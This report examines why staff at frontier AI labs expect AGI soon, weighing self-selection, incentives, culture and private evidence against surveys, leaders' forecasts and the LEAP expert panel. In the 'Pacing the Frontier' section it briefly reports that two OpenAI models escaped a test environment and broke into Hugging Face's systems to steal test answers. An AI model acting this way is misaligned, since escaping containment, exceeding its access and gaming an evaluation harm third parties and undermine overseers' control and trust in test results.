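# Why staff at frontier AI labs expect AGI soon: selection, incentives, culture and private evidence

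## What could explain the early dates, and what would each explanation lead us to see?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people who lead or work at these labs say AGI is at most a few years away, while many researchers elsewhere give later dates. How much weight others should give an insider's date depends partly on how the insider arrived at it.

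A timeline, in this field, is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive. Some people give a single year. Others give probabilities, and the year that gets reported then depends on how someone summarises them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote on his blog in 2011 that his forecast was a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with a mode, or most likely year, of 2025 and a mean, or average, of 2028. Dwarkesh Patel later asked Legg about that post in the podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%, and added that he would not be surprised if 2028 passed without it.

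Much of the disagreement over timelines is about scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computing power and data. Performance has risen with both in a fairly regular way, and believers in scaling expected this to carry AI most of the way to AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, associates dates between the late 2020s and early 2030s with the view that current designs need only incremental improvement. It associates dates in the 2050s or later with the view that today's neural networks will hit fundamental limits. Legg is among those in between. He told Patel that models would probably need a new component for quickly memorising specific events, but he still gave an early date.

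### Why definitions must match

Two people's dates for AGI can be compared only if they mean the same thing by the term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Some forecasters mean a system that matches the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task, and others mean AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A survey two decades ago collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026).

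Legg, for example, has given different dates for different definitions of AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gives even odds by 2028 for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which could also produce work such as new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. Comparing his date for minimal AGI with a colleague's date for full AGI could suggest that they disagree by several years, even if their forecasts for each are the same.

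Forecasters also differ over which event they are dating. A capability first exists inside a company, then spreads into products, and later affects productivity or employment. Productivity gains appeared across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity, though software can spread much faster. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right, as Sarma and colleagues point out. They also find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

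A loose definition of AGI also lets people favour thresholds that suit their scientific, commercial or regulatory purposes, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that neither offered a definition or a test. Outside specialists disputed the label in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Once people say that AGI is already here, the disagreement is largely about what the term means rather than when AGI will arrive.

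### Four explanations

For *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) interviewed researchers at AI companies and universities about a related question, whether AI will soon improve itself with little human help. The interviewees gave three reasons why opinion is split between companies and academia: people who expect this go to work at the companies, people there have watched progress from close up, and companies want to impress investors. The influence of colleagues could also help explain the split.

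**Self-selection.** People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to join a lab and stay there, and labs may be more likely to hire them. Legg told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, years before he co-founded DeepMind, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He reasoned that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, making algorithms that could exploit them increasingly valuable, and that during the 2020s it would then become possible to train models on more data than a person meets in a lifetime. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that optimism about AI draws people into the field for reasons partly separate from expertise, so the field's forecasts should run earlier than those of randomly chosen people who became equally well informed. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to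 rule out as the real cause of the earlier forecasts. Selection can matter even if nobody reasons badly. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2015) describes a juror who knows that an attorney will pick experts favourable to the attorney's side. The juror may discount an expert's testimony without suspecting that expert of any bias.

**Incentives.** An incentive effect occurs when people give earlier dates, knowingly or not, because they gain from doing so. Early dates attract money and talent, and labs need a lot of both. Lawfare, a site about law and national security, pointed out that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for AGI by 2027 while raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on that thesis. But someone who sincerely expected AGI by 2027 would also have an excellent reason to start such a fund, so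 the financial stake could be a result of the belief as easily as its cause.

**Culture.** People may also change their beliefs after joining a lab because of what their colleagues think and treat as normal. Vavova (2016) discusses a close parallel in *Irrelevant Influences*. G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction (between statements true by meaning alone and statements true because of how the world is), while those from Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. AI researchers' views might diverge in a similar way. Field's interviewees reported that at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, discussions of self-improving AI regularly reach lead researchers and chief executives, while in universities the subject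 comes up less often and meets more scepticism. A few years in either setting could change when someone expects AGI, even if they learned nothing new about the models.

**Private evidence.** Insiders know some facts about AI progress that outsiders don't, or don't yet. OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, a model much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for ten months. Staff who had seen those models had a legitimate reason to revise their dates before anyone else. Buck and Anders give both examples in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the safety group Redwood Research. They roughly guess that a well-connected outsider would gain about as much from inside access as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. Employees mostly learn their own company's secrets, not its rivals'. One of Field's interviewees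 instead stressed the first-person experience of how fast things had gone inside the labs. This is harder to classify, because outsiders can eventually learn how fast progress was, but the impression it leaves on people who lived through it together is closer to culture.

### How the explanations combine

All four explanations can apply at once, even to one person. An engineer might join a lab because she expects AGI soon, hear the same view at lunch every day, watch an unreleased model pass a test she thought was years off, and own shares that rise with the company's prospects. The causes also reinforce each other. A lab that hires people who expect AGI soon ends up with stronger norms around that view, which may make doubters less comfortable staying.

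A person's stated date is the one they give in public, and their held date is the one they believe. Self-selection, culture and private evidence all affect the held date, which the person can then report honestly. Only incentives can make the two dates differ, but they can also change the held date, since an employee with shares may sincerely come to believe a convenient one. Repeating the office consensus without believing it, in order to get along, counts as an incentive effect rather than a cultural one because the employee gains from it.

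With these terms, the gap between insiders and comparable outsiders (researchers with similar technical training who do not work at a frontier lab) splits into three parts:

*gap in stated dates = difference before joining + extra change since joining + difference between stated and held dates*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that lab staff publicly predict AGI in 2030, while comparable outsiders say, and believe, 2040. In a trustworthy anonymous survey, the same staff say 2031, so public overstatement accounts for one year of the ten-year gap. When they joined, they expected AGI in 2036 and comparable outsiders expected it in 2042, so another six years of the gap existed before they started work. Since then, staff forecasts have moved five years earlier and outsiders' forecasts two, which accounts for the remaining three years. Those three years come from something that happened after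 staff joined, whether the influence of colleagues, private evidence, or financial incentives that changed what they sincerely believe. This calculation can't separate those causes, and it will be misleading if staff who moved towards later dates have already left.

### What each explanation would lead one to see

The cells below describe what an observer should find if one explanation were the only one at work.

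| | Self-selection | Incentives | Culture | Private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap between insiders and comparable outsiders** | Already there among new recruits | Widest among those who gain most from early dates, such as founders raising money | Grows with time at the lab; varies with the norms of each lab or team | Widest among staff with access to unreleased work; narrows once the facts are public |
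| **Beliefs before joining** | Earlier than those of comparable outsiders | Much the same as outsiders' | Much the same as outsiders' | Much the same as outsiders' |
| **Beliefs after leaving** | Stay early | Move later once the stake has gone | Drift towards the views of new colleagues | Stay early at first; outsiders then catch up |
| **Public against anonymous answers** | Same | Public dates earlier if the speaker exaggerates knowingly; same if the belief is sincere | Same | Same |
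| **Accuracy of past forecasts** | Depends on whether the early believers were right; working at a lab adds nothing | Too early, above all in public | No advantage; colleagues make similar errors | Better than outsiders', mainly over short periods |

Beliefs recorded before people joined a lab are the best test of self-selection, because people who have changed their minds can easily misremember their new view as one they always held. Legg's account of 2001 is a recollection, although his 2011 post already described the forecast as unchanged "once again". The views of people who have left are harder to interpret. Some leave because they have come to doubt that AGI is near and others because its nearness alarms them, and many keep their shares, so they may still have the old incentives.

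If staff give the same dates in anonymous surveys as they do in public, that is evidence against deliberate hype but not against sincere wishful thinking. A good forecasting record wouldn't by itself show that staff have private information, because people who joined the labs on a correct hunch would also forecast well. Stronger evidence would be insiders forecasting better than outsiders specifically on questions where they had access to unpublished information, and losing that advantage once the information became public.

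Even if self-selection explained the whole gap, the early dates could still be right. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, distinguishes the grounds for a belief from its other causes. Remembering that a friend's baby is named Owen both causes the belief that the baby is a boy and supports it. Owning shares in a lab may cause a belief about when AGI will arrive without supporting it, but that does not make the belief false. Vavova argues that learning of such an influence should lower a person's confidence only to the extent that it gives independent reason to think they are mistaken. The same applies when judging someone else's belief. Ballantyne borrows the case of a father at a school music contest who insists that his son outplayed a rival. Others in the audience have good reason to discount his opinion, but the son may still have played better.

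## What dates do lab leaders and their staff give?

Leaders of frontier labs have given dates for AGI many times in essays, interviews and conference talks, but most of their employees have never given one in public. The main evidence of what staff expect is a survey at one company and a statement that more than a thousand lab employees signed, and neither includes an AGI date.

### The leaders

Four leaders gave these forecasts around 2025 and in early 2026:

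| Leader | Around 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Dario Amodei, Anthropic** | "Powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic's submission to the White House, March 2025) | Perhaps only one or two years away, possibly much longer (essay, January) |
| **Sam Altman, OpenAI** | AGI probably before January 2029 (Bloomberg interview, January 2025) | Early superintelligence perhaps a couple of years away (speech in New Delhi, February) |
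| **Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind** | AGI in five to ten years (press briefing, March 2025) | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade (Davos, January) |
| **Elon Musk, xAI** | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 (post on X, December 2024) | The same by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest (Davos, January) |

Some of the differences come from wording. Amodei avoids the term AGI and talks about "powerful AI", which his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks at a time. He wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026, which is only the earliest date in a range. Five months later Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a much stronger claim because it is a central forecast. In *The Adolescence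 of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei again said only how soon powerful AI could arrive.

Altman's statements are harder to compare because he changed which milestone he was forecasting. His 2025 forecast was for AGI, and his 2026 one was for early versions of superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Between the two forecasts, in October 2025, he said OpenAI aimed to have an AI system that could do the work of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might fail to meet these goals. Such goals show what a leader thinks is achievable, but companies often set goals that they have less than an even chance of meeting. By September 2026, Altman's colleague Brockman was saying that AGI had more or less arrived.

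Under Hassabis's demanding definition, AGI must have all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity to come up with new scientific theories. His March 2025 forecast pointed to 2030–2035. Legg's forecast for full AGI works out at about 2031–2034, so the two DeepMind founders seem to disagree only if one compares Hassabis's date with Legg's date for minimal AGI.

Musk has kept his definition fixed and moved the date. Thirteen months after his first forecast, the deadline was a year or two later.

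Different definitions don't fully explain why the leaders' dates differ. Amodei's standard is roughly as demanding as Hassabis's, yet in March 2025 their dates were at least three years apart. Both men could see unreleased models and led organisations that gain from excitement about AI, so neither inside access nor a financial interest leads everyone to the same date. But Anthropic has to raise money from investors, while Google can fund DeepMind out of its profits, so the incentive explanation would also predict an earlier date from Amodei. Four leaders are too few to tell whether incentives caused the gap.

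In one of his best-known forecasts of 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Fortune (2025) reported. This forecast can't be converted into an AGI date, because job losses could lag well behind AGI, and AI might also replace many junior office workers while still being far from able to do nearly all intellectual work.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

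The most detailed evidence on staff comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026). They mainly wanted to know whether people disagree about AI's economic effects because they disagree about how capable it will become.

The main results were:

| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
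|---|---|---|
| **AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030** | 91% | 39% |
| **Average share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030** | 75% | 28% (those with jobs) |
| **AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030** | Over half | 5% (those with jobs) |
| **A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI** | 59% | 26% (those who use AI at work) |
| **Economic growth in 2030 implied by the median person's answers** | 17.1% | 5.4% |

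The Nobel question was one of eight about capabilities. The researchers listed tasks ranging from everyday emails to Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled professional. They told people to judge only what would be technically possible, whether or not any company would use AI that way. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI can do today but different ones about the next few years.

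According to Park, Anthropic polled staff in all departments between 9 and 12 August and did not weight the answers. Between 11 and 23 August, the polling company Morning Consult questioned US adults who had signed up to its online panel, and weighted the results to match the adult population by age, sex, race, education, region and income. The panel left out people who don't use the internet. Half of the adults answered questions about 2027 and half about 2030, while all staff answered questions about 2030.

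Adults could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. The researchers left those people out of the percentages. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The second is that the respondents may not be typical of Anthropic's staff. The company had about 3,000 employees in late 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*, so unless it has shrunk since then, at most about 44% of staff took part. They may have been more enthusiastic about AI than those who didn't. They were also answering their own employer, which might have discouraged replies at odds with the company's public position. The researchers stress that the answers are not Anthropic's plans or its official forecast.

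The 91% figure is the weaker guide to whether staff expect AGI, because AI can contribute to a Nobel-level discovery without being general. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that does little besides predict the structures of proteins. The question about people's own work is closer to the definition of AGI, and staff were much more divided on it. Over half expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but a large minority did not.

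That minority's view is hard to reconcile with the forecast their company gave the White House in 2025. If, by early 2027, AI could outperform Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work unsupervised for weeks, it should be able to do nearly all of an office worker's job by 2030. Some staff may have been thinking of parts of their work that need a human for reasons other than ability, such as meeting clients or taking legal responsibility. Others presumably expected slower progress than their leaders did. Either way, a leader's date is a poor guide to what the staff believe.

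The growth rates need even more caution, because they come from an economic model rather than from staff's own growth forecasts. Sacher and colleagues calculated the figure of 17.1% economic growth in 2030 by feeding each person's answers about capabilities, adoption, autonomy, time savings and re-employment into the model. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* uses the same model for its scenarios. In the most extreme one, AI is more productive than people at the vast majority of knowledge-work tasks and does nearly all of them autonomously, which would probably require AI that improves itself. That scenario also assumes that companies adopt AI quickly, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that adoption is often slower than many in the tech industry predict.

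Beliefs about time savings contributed the most to the difference between 17.1% and 5.4%. People probably judge time savings from their own jobs. An Anthropic engineer who finishes a task in a quarter of the usual time may be right about her own work but wrong to assume that nurses or site managers will save a similar amount. The calculation includes only people who answered every relevant question: 1,093 of the 1,334 staff, but only 3,259 members of the public, about three-fifths of those asked about 2030. People who could answer every question may have stronger views about AI than those who could not.

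The public results were fairly stable when Morning Consult repeated the questions with 7,613 adults in September. Implied growth was 5.6%. The largest change was in the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which rose from 39% to 44%.

### Why the public is the wrong comparison

Comparing staff with the public cannot separate the effects of self-selection, incentives, culture and private evidence, since any of the four would produce a gap like this one. Anthropic's employees also differ from the average American in education, occupation and familiarity with AI. Software engineers at a bank who have never worked at a frontier lab might still answer more like Anthropic's staff than like the public.

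Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups share much the same theory of the labour market but have had different experiences of what AI can do. The claim about a shared theory is well supported, but the survey can't establish the claim about experience, because staff who joined Anthropic already expecting rapid progress would show the same pattern.

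The near-agreement about today's AI is more informative. If staff expected rapid progress mainly because they had used much stronger unreleased models, we might expect them to rate current AI more highly than the public does, but they mostly didn't. Private evidence could still affect their forecasts in other ways. For example, staff might know that a new training method is working well before it has produced a model with new abilities. The public may also have given similar answers for worse reasons, such as overestimating today's AI on some tasks.

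### What staff see at work

Anthropic's employees do have unusual working lives. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. The company was writing more code per person, closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. The same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Over the same period, junior technical jobs made up a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring.

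Someone who has watched this happen has a reason to expect AI to take over more work. This evidence was partly private, since outsiders could not read these figures until October, two months after the staff survey. But Anthropic has rebuilt its working practices around AI much more thoroughly than most companies have. Its employees see what AI can do under very favourable conditions, which tells them more about its capability than about how soon other workplaces will change.

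In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. It reported that they used Claude, its AI model, in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive, but that they could fully delegate no more than about 20% of their work to it. A year later, staff expected AI to be able to cover an average of 75% of their working time by 2030. The 20% and 75% figures measure different things, because AI can do much of a task that still needs a person to check it, but the expected change is still large.

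In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire for the earlier survey, respondents predicted how much of their work would involve Claude 12 months later and how much they could fully delegate by then. They also gave their role and start date, so anyone with the individual answers could compare new recruits with longer-serving colleagues, and both groups' predictions with what happened by August 2026. These forecasts were about the respondents' own jobs rather than AGI, but people can check them much sooner.

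Individual employees have sometimes been more specific. In 2024 Avital Balwit, Anthropic's 25-year-old chief of staff, wrote in the magazine Palladium that "the next three years might be the last few years that I work." Fortune (2024) reported that working at Anthropic had cemented this belief. Either private evidence or the influence of colleagues could explain this. Striking statements like hers attract attention, so they are a poor guide to what a typical employee thinks.

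### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 employees of several competing labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement to the US government. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the government to support an international effort to develop them. The part closest to a forecast, as The Decoder paraphrases it in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, is that the leading companies believe they are on the verge of automating AI research.

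This is a striking claim for so many insiders to sign, but it gives no year. It also describes what the companies believe, and a signer could want better tools for slowing down while doubting that the companies are right. Automated AI research is also different from AGI, since a system might design and train better models but still be poor at teaching or running a business. People who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, tend to think that those abilities would soon follow. Someone who doubts this could agree with the whole statement and still expect AGI in 2045.

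*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a handful from elsewhere. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the list had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

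Anthropic's 533 signatories come to about 18% of the 3,000 people it employed in late 2025, and a smaller share if it has grown since. Google and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people or more, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the number who signed at each company is weak evidence of what its frontier AI staff think. The signatories also included people who weren't researchers, among them a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

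Nearly half of the signatories came from Anthropic, though it is much smaller than Google or Meta. Its staff may be more convinced that automated research is close, but they may equally have been more worried about the consequences, or more comfortable signing something that their chief executive had signed. An employee who didn't sign might have disagreed with the proposal, not seen it in time, or preferred to stay out of politics.

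Even those who signed had different views on policy. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. People with identical timelines could still disagree on these questions.

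The statement's timing is another reason for caution. Shortly before it appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan that many signers probably had "a general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. An employee alarmed by the incident might have signed without changing her view of when AGI would arrive.

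Of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, 267, or nearly a quarter, signed anonymously, giving only their employer. An anonymous signer gets no personal credit, so these signatures fit badly with the idea that lab employees talk about rapid progress only because it makes them look good. Anonymity does less to rule out financial motives. Saying that a company is close to automating its own research also advertises its models, and a signer who owns shares in that company could benefit without being named.

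## Do lab staff expect AGI sooner than similar researchers elsewhere?

Comparing lab staff with similar researchers elsewhere is a better test than Anthropic's comparison with the public. The closest evidence comes from a large expert panel, in which people from the AI industry made much the same forecasts as academics, economists and policy researchers. But only about a quarter of the panel's industry members worked at the leading AI companies, so the others could have masked even a large difference between lab staff and outsiders. The result therefore doesn't show that only the labs' leaders expect AGI early.

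### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The institute surveys the same people about AI roughly once a month and plans to do so for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds. The panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public.

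The researchers looked for the kinds of experts that policymakers would be likely to consult:

| Group | Where the researchers looked | People identified | Of these, took part | Final group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer scientists** | Highly cited authors; authors of top-rated papers at leading AI conferences | 719 | 61 | 76 |
| **Economists** | Leading economists and authors on the economics of AI | 773 | 66 | 68 |
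| **Industry** | People who had worked on leading models or at heavily funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 | 76 |
| **Policy** | Research staff at think tanks and similar organisations | 881 | 96 | 119 |

The final groups are larger partly because people could recommend others for the panel. The researchers sorted everyone by current employer, so a highly cited academic who had moved to a lab counted as industry. Experts earned $2,000 for a full year of surveys and could win prizes for accuracy. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

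Murphy and colleagues compared the four groups on 14 questions where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Many questions asked about several years, or for low and high estimates as well as a central one, which made 68 forecasts in all. Comparing all six pairs of groups on each forecast gave 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, meaning that a gap that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the two groups held the same views.

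Murphy and colleagues say this is similar to what chance would produce. They think it raises questions about the popular beliefs that economists tend to be sceptical of AI progress and that employees of AI companies tend to be more optimistic about it. They also warn that splitting the panel into groups makes real differences harder to detect.

Chance would produce about 20 significant results in 408 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, it would produce 32 or more only about once in a hundred times. They aren't independent, because the same people answered all the questions, and someone who expects AI to do well on a maths test in 2027 will usually expect it to do well in 2030 too. The excess could therefore easily be luck, but it makes the result a little less reassuring than "similar to chance" suggests.

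Computer scientists are the closest group in LEAP to comparable outsiders, but only 68 of the 408 comparisons were between them and industry members. The other 340 involved economists or policy staff. A count of significant results also doesn't show which group expected faster progress. Industry members might have given slightly faster forecasts than computer scientists on nearly all 68 comparisons, with each difference too small to reach significance, and the count would have been much the same.

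None of the 14 questions was about when AGI would arrive. Several were about outcomes that depend heavily on things other than AI's abilities, such as the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will provide, or the share of new drug sales that will come from AI-discovered drugs. A lab employee who expects AGI in 2029 may think that clinical trials will still take years, and so give the same answer about drugs as an economist who expects AGI in 2050.

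### How large a difference could LEAP have missed?

Statisticians often want a test to have an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level. For two groups with *n₁* and *n₂* members, the smallest difference in averages that meets this standard is roughly:

*detectable gap = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations*

A comparison of 76 computer scientists with 76 industry members can detect a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The comparison would be a reasonable test if everyone in the industry group worked at a frontier lab.

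But only 20 of the 76 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Another 21 had contributed to leading language models or worked for other large AI developers or heavily funded AI companies. The remaining 35 joined the panel by other routes, such as their academic papers or a recommendation.

If the other 56 think as the computer scientists do, the group's average moves by only 20/76 of the difference between the 20 and the computer scientists. To shift that average by 0.45 standard deviations, the 20 would have to differ from the computer scientists by 0.45 × 76/20, or about 1.7 standard deviations.

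This is a huge gap. On LEAP's question about rapid AI progress by 2030, experts' average answer was 23%, and the middle half answered between 10% and 30%, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. The 20 would have had to average nearly 50% for the comparison to detect the difference reliably. If they had averaged 38%, one standard deviation above everyone else, the comparison would have had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

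The calculation assumes that answers follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, while LEAP used a rank-based test, which is better suited to lopsided answers. It also assumes that all 152 people answered every question, but 23% fewer experts completed the second round than the first, so the detectable gap was somewhat larger on later questions. Some of the other 56 industry members probably share the outlook of lab staff, though, in which case the 20 would not need to differ by as much as 1.7.

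The biggest simplification is that the calculation covers one question at a time. A test that pools many questions can detect a smaller gap, because some of the random variation cancels out. Suppose people's answers to any two of the 14 questions have a correlation of 0.3 (an invented figure), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A test that averaged each person's answers could then detect a gap between the groups of about 0.27 standard deviations. The 20 would have to differ by about 1.0, which is much less than a single question requires but still a lot. Murphy and colleagues counted significant results instead of pooling the answers like this.

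LEAP's researchers could run a more sensitive test on data they already have by comparing the 20 lab staff directly with the 76 computer scientists. This would reliably detect a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations on a single question, less than half the gap that the comparison between whole groups requires.

Even then, the 20 might not be typical of lab staff. Employees of the ten labs behind the most computationally intensive models made up 18% of the people LEAP invited but only 8% of those who took part. Murphy and colleagues reweighted their overall results to allow for this, but not the comparisons between groups. Reweighting also can't correct for differences between lab employees who agree to a monthly survey and colleagues who are too busy or not interested.

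The outsiders may be unusual as well. The researchers counted anyone whose work focuses on AI safety as affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. By this broad definition, 28% of respondents were affiliated, compared with 14% of those invited. If these people think about AI more like lab staff do, having so many of them among the outsiders would make the difference between outsiders and lab staff look smaller.

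### Predicting the panel's opinion

The wording of some of LEAP's questions could also have hidden differences. The question about rapid progress described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. Respondents estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened, rather than how likely each scenario was.

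Murphy and colleagues at first reported the average answer of 23% as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, titotal, followed up another user's complaint and argued that this confused three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it.

In an invented example, an expert named Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 75% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't, so her best estimate of the share who will choose "rapid" is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 10%, or 23%. Another expert, Bob, thinks there is only a 5% chance of rapid progress. He expects 80% to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, so his estimate is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20%, which is also 23%. Ann and Bob give the same answer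 even though Ann considers rapid progress four times as likely as Bob does.

The institute corrected the wording of its report but defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, while a panel vote gives a definite result for scoring forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that some people will call progress rapid whatever happens, and that it is useful to have even them predict what their peers will say. He also thought the issue did not much affect the report's findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report did not depend on this question, but suspected that many people had answered the wrong version of it. At least one superforecaster admitted doing so.

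titotal's proposed remedy was to ask for people's own probabilities as well as something that researchers can score. This seems right, particularly for comparing groups, because asking people to predict a shared vote shrinks the differences between them. Suppose a lab employee gives rapid progress a 50% chance and a professor gives it 10%, and both agree with Ann about how the panel would vote. The employee should answer 42.5% and the professor 16.5%. A 40-point disagreement about AI has become a 26-point disagreement about the panel. According to titotal, two of LEAP's other early questions had similar wording.

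### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP asked about AGI itself in a round from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

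The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a central date of 2047.

These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so they are not the years by which the forecasters think AGI is more likely than not. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions, and possibly no single expert gave that set of answers.

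Lab leaders give far earlier dates. Part of the difference comes from the definition, since a system could do most office work well and still not meet it because it was too expensive or fell short in a few occupations. The panel must also agree, which adds a further delay. Someone at a lab who expects to see AGI in 2029 might think that a majority of economists, academics and policy researchers would not accept it until 2033. But these details seem unlikely to explain a gap of two or three decades.

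The institute's summary does not show whether the labs' employees also give earlier dates than the panel, because it combines industry members with all the other experts in one figure. A separate figure for industry would help, but it would have the same weakness as the earlier comparisons unless lab staff made up much more of the group.

Few superforecasters are likely to have inside access to a lab or a large financial stake in one. In 2025, when they disagreed with experts about AI, they had usually expected less progress. By spring 2026, their date for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. Over the previous nine months, they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had. People can therefore come to expect AGI sooner without working at a lab, and their views can change quickly enough that comparing surveys from different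 years may mislead.

### A second survey with few lab staff

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, ran a similar survey between October 2025 and February 2026, mainly to learn what economists expected. They contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 (3%) completed the survey: 90 economists, 30 people from the AI industry and 27 from AI policy. That response rate is low, though the survey took eight hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour. After removing people who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 industry staff and 25 policy staff.

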